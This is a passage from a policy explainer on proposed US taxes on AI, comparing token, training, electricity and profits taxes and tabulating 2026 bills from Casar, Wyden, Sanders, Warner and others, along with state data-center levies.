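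Casar's bill already includes an index of this kind, tying the rate to an official measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work. The rates are lowest when this measure is at 5 percent or below and rise when it goes higher, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Unemployment is easy to measure, but AI is only one of its causes. When the pandemic pushed US unemployment to almost 15 percent in April 2020, a formula like this would have raised the tax on AI. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary emergency.

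An index works best for harm that is frequent and gradual, such as fraud or job losses. It would be useless against a single catastrophe, because it would stay at zero until the catastrophe happened. The government could instead count near misses, such as attempts to make a weapon with a model's help. But it would learn of many of these from the developers, who would owe more tax for each one they reported.

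An index for the whole industry also gives each company little reason to be careful, because its rate goes up even if another company causes most of the harm. Charging each company for its own harm would solve this, but courts already do something similar when they award damages.

### The case against any special tax

Many economists would rather not tax AI separately at all. Some of their objections apply to any AI tax:

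- It raises costs for everyone who uses AI, including people who use it well. Gordon and Patel point out that a token tax doesn't distinguish productive use from wasteful use.
- It may push the industry abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that a tax would slow American developers while others kept going, and named China.
- It treats one technology differently from others. The Tax Foundation denies that the tax system favors automation in the first place, because companies can deduct wages in full but can't always do so for equipment.

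Casar responds to the last point that employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI. The employer's share is 7.65 percent of most wages, so replacing a worker who earns $80,000 saves the employer $6,120 in tax. If the AI service that does the work costs $20,000 a year, a 3 percent tax on it is $600. Casar is right that the payroll tax favors replacing workers with AI, but the 3 percent tax would offset only about a tenth of that saving.

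Other objections apply especially to a tax on training. A company owes the tax before the model has earned anything, and possibly while the company is losing money. Because the tax falls on investment, ITIF and other critics expect it to hold back innovation. A company can also move a training run to another country more easily than it can move its customers. A token tax avoids most of these problems because the company pays only when it sells something.

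Critics usually want to tax profits instead. According to Leddy, the Tax Foundation argues that this would capture the gains from AI without making the US less competitive, while Patel and Gordon would change how the country taxes capital in general. A profits tax rarely stops a worthwhile project. If a run costs $100 million and earns $130 million, a 21 percent tax on the $30 million profit still leaves the developer $23.7 million better off. The developer would therefore still have reason to go ahead if the run was expected to do $50 million of harm to other people.

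A tax on profits also raises little from unprofitable companies. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, and that five large companies that supply chips, computing or AI products received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

The objection about investment is strong against a tax meant to raise revenue, since there are less damaging ways to raise it. It is much weaker against a tax meant to slow the largest runs, because reducing investment in those runs is the purpose. The objection about relocation is serious for both taxes. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns that blocking data centers would send the work overseas. But he also wants to abolish subsidies for data centers, and predicts that companies will build them anyway because demand is so high. If so, a modest tax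 probably wouldn't drive companies away either, though a tax of ten times the cost of computing might.

### What legislators have proposed

None of the main proposals before Congress charges by the amount of training, and none had become law by early December 2026.

| Sponsor | Tax base | Stage | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | value of tokens or AI revenue | bill, August 2026 | none until the company uses or sells the model |
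| Wyden | receipts of data center operators | draft text, October 2026 | a small charge |
| Salinas | electricity that data centers use | bill, August 2026 | a very small charge |
| Warren | energy that data centers use | article, May 2026 | depends on the rate |
| Sanders | half of a company's shares | bill, June 2026 | helps decide which companies owe the tax |
| Warner | none, but ends a tax break for AI data centers | bill, July 2026 | makes new data centers more expensive |

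Casar's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is the most detailed proposal for a tax on use. Its stated purpose is to tax "token usage". Companies would owe 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their AI sales, whichever is larger, and the rates would rise with unemployment. The tax on tokens would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the sales, which could happen at a company that uses its own models heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic would together owe about $3 billion a year on their sales as of August 2026, if all their revenue were taxable. At the compute rate used above, the tax on GPT-6 Astra's training run alone would be three times that.

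The bill also tries to cover downloadable models. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that runs such a model itself would owe the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. That closes a gap in Irwin and colleagues' plan, but officials would have to determine why a company employed fewer people.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, is the only one in the table that refers to training compute. But a company would hand over the same share of its stock whether it trained one model above the bill's threshold or fifty.

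Wyden and Senator Mark Warner would also make data centers more expensive by removing tax breaks. Both would end bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. The Tax Foundation says Warner's bill exempts buildings with a high environmental rating. Wyden's draft would also end research tax credits for data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

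Support isn't strictly partisan. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", and in one poll that Ramzanali cites, 64 percent of voters in closely contested states favored new taxes on AI and large technology companies. But Congress has struggled to pass even a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centers. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reported that the House approved one and a single Democratic senator blocked it in September 2026 for not going far enough.

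States have gone further, though they too have targeted data centers. Besides the electricity tax that Virginia lawmakers approved, a state Senate committee proposed a fee on data centers' emergency diesel generators. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that the same plan would have kept a sales tax exemption worth nearly $2 billion a year to the industry.

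One proposal in California could have taxed training by accident. As a candidate for governor, Tom Steyer wanted large AI companies to pay "a fraction of a cent" on each unit of data they process, according to Bloomberg Government, but he didn't name a rate. If the unit is a token, the tax would cover training as well as use. At a thousandth of a cent per token, the tax on the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would be $156 million. It would be the same for a model a tenth of the size trained on the same text.
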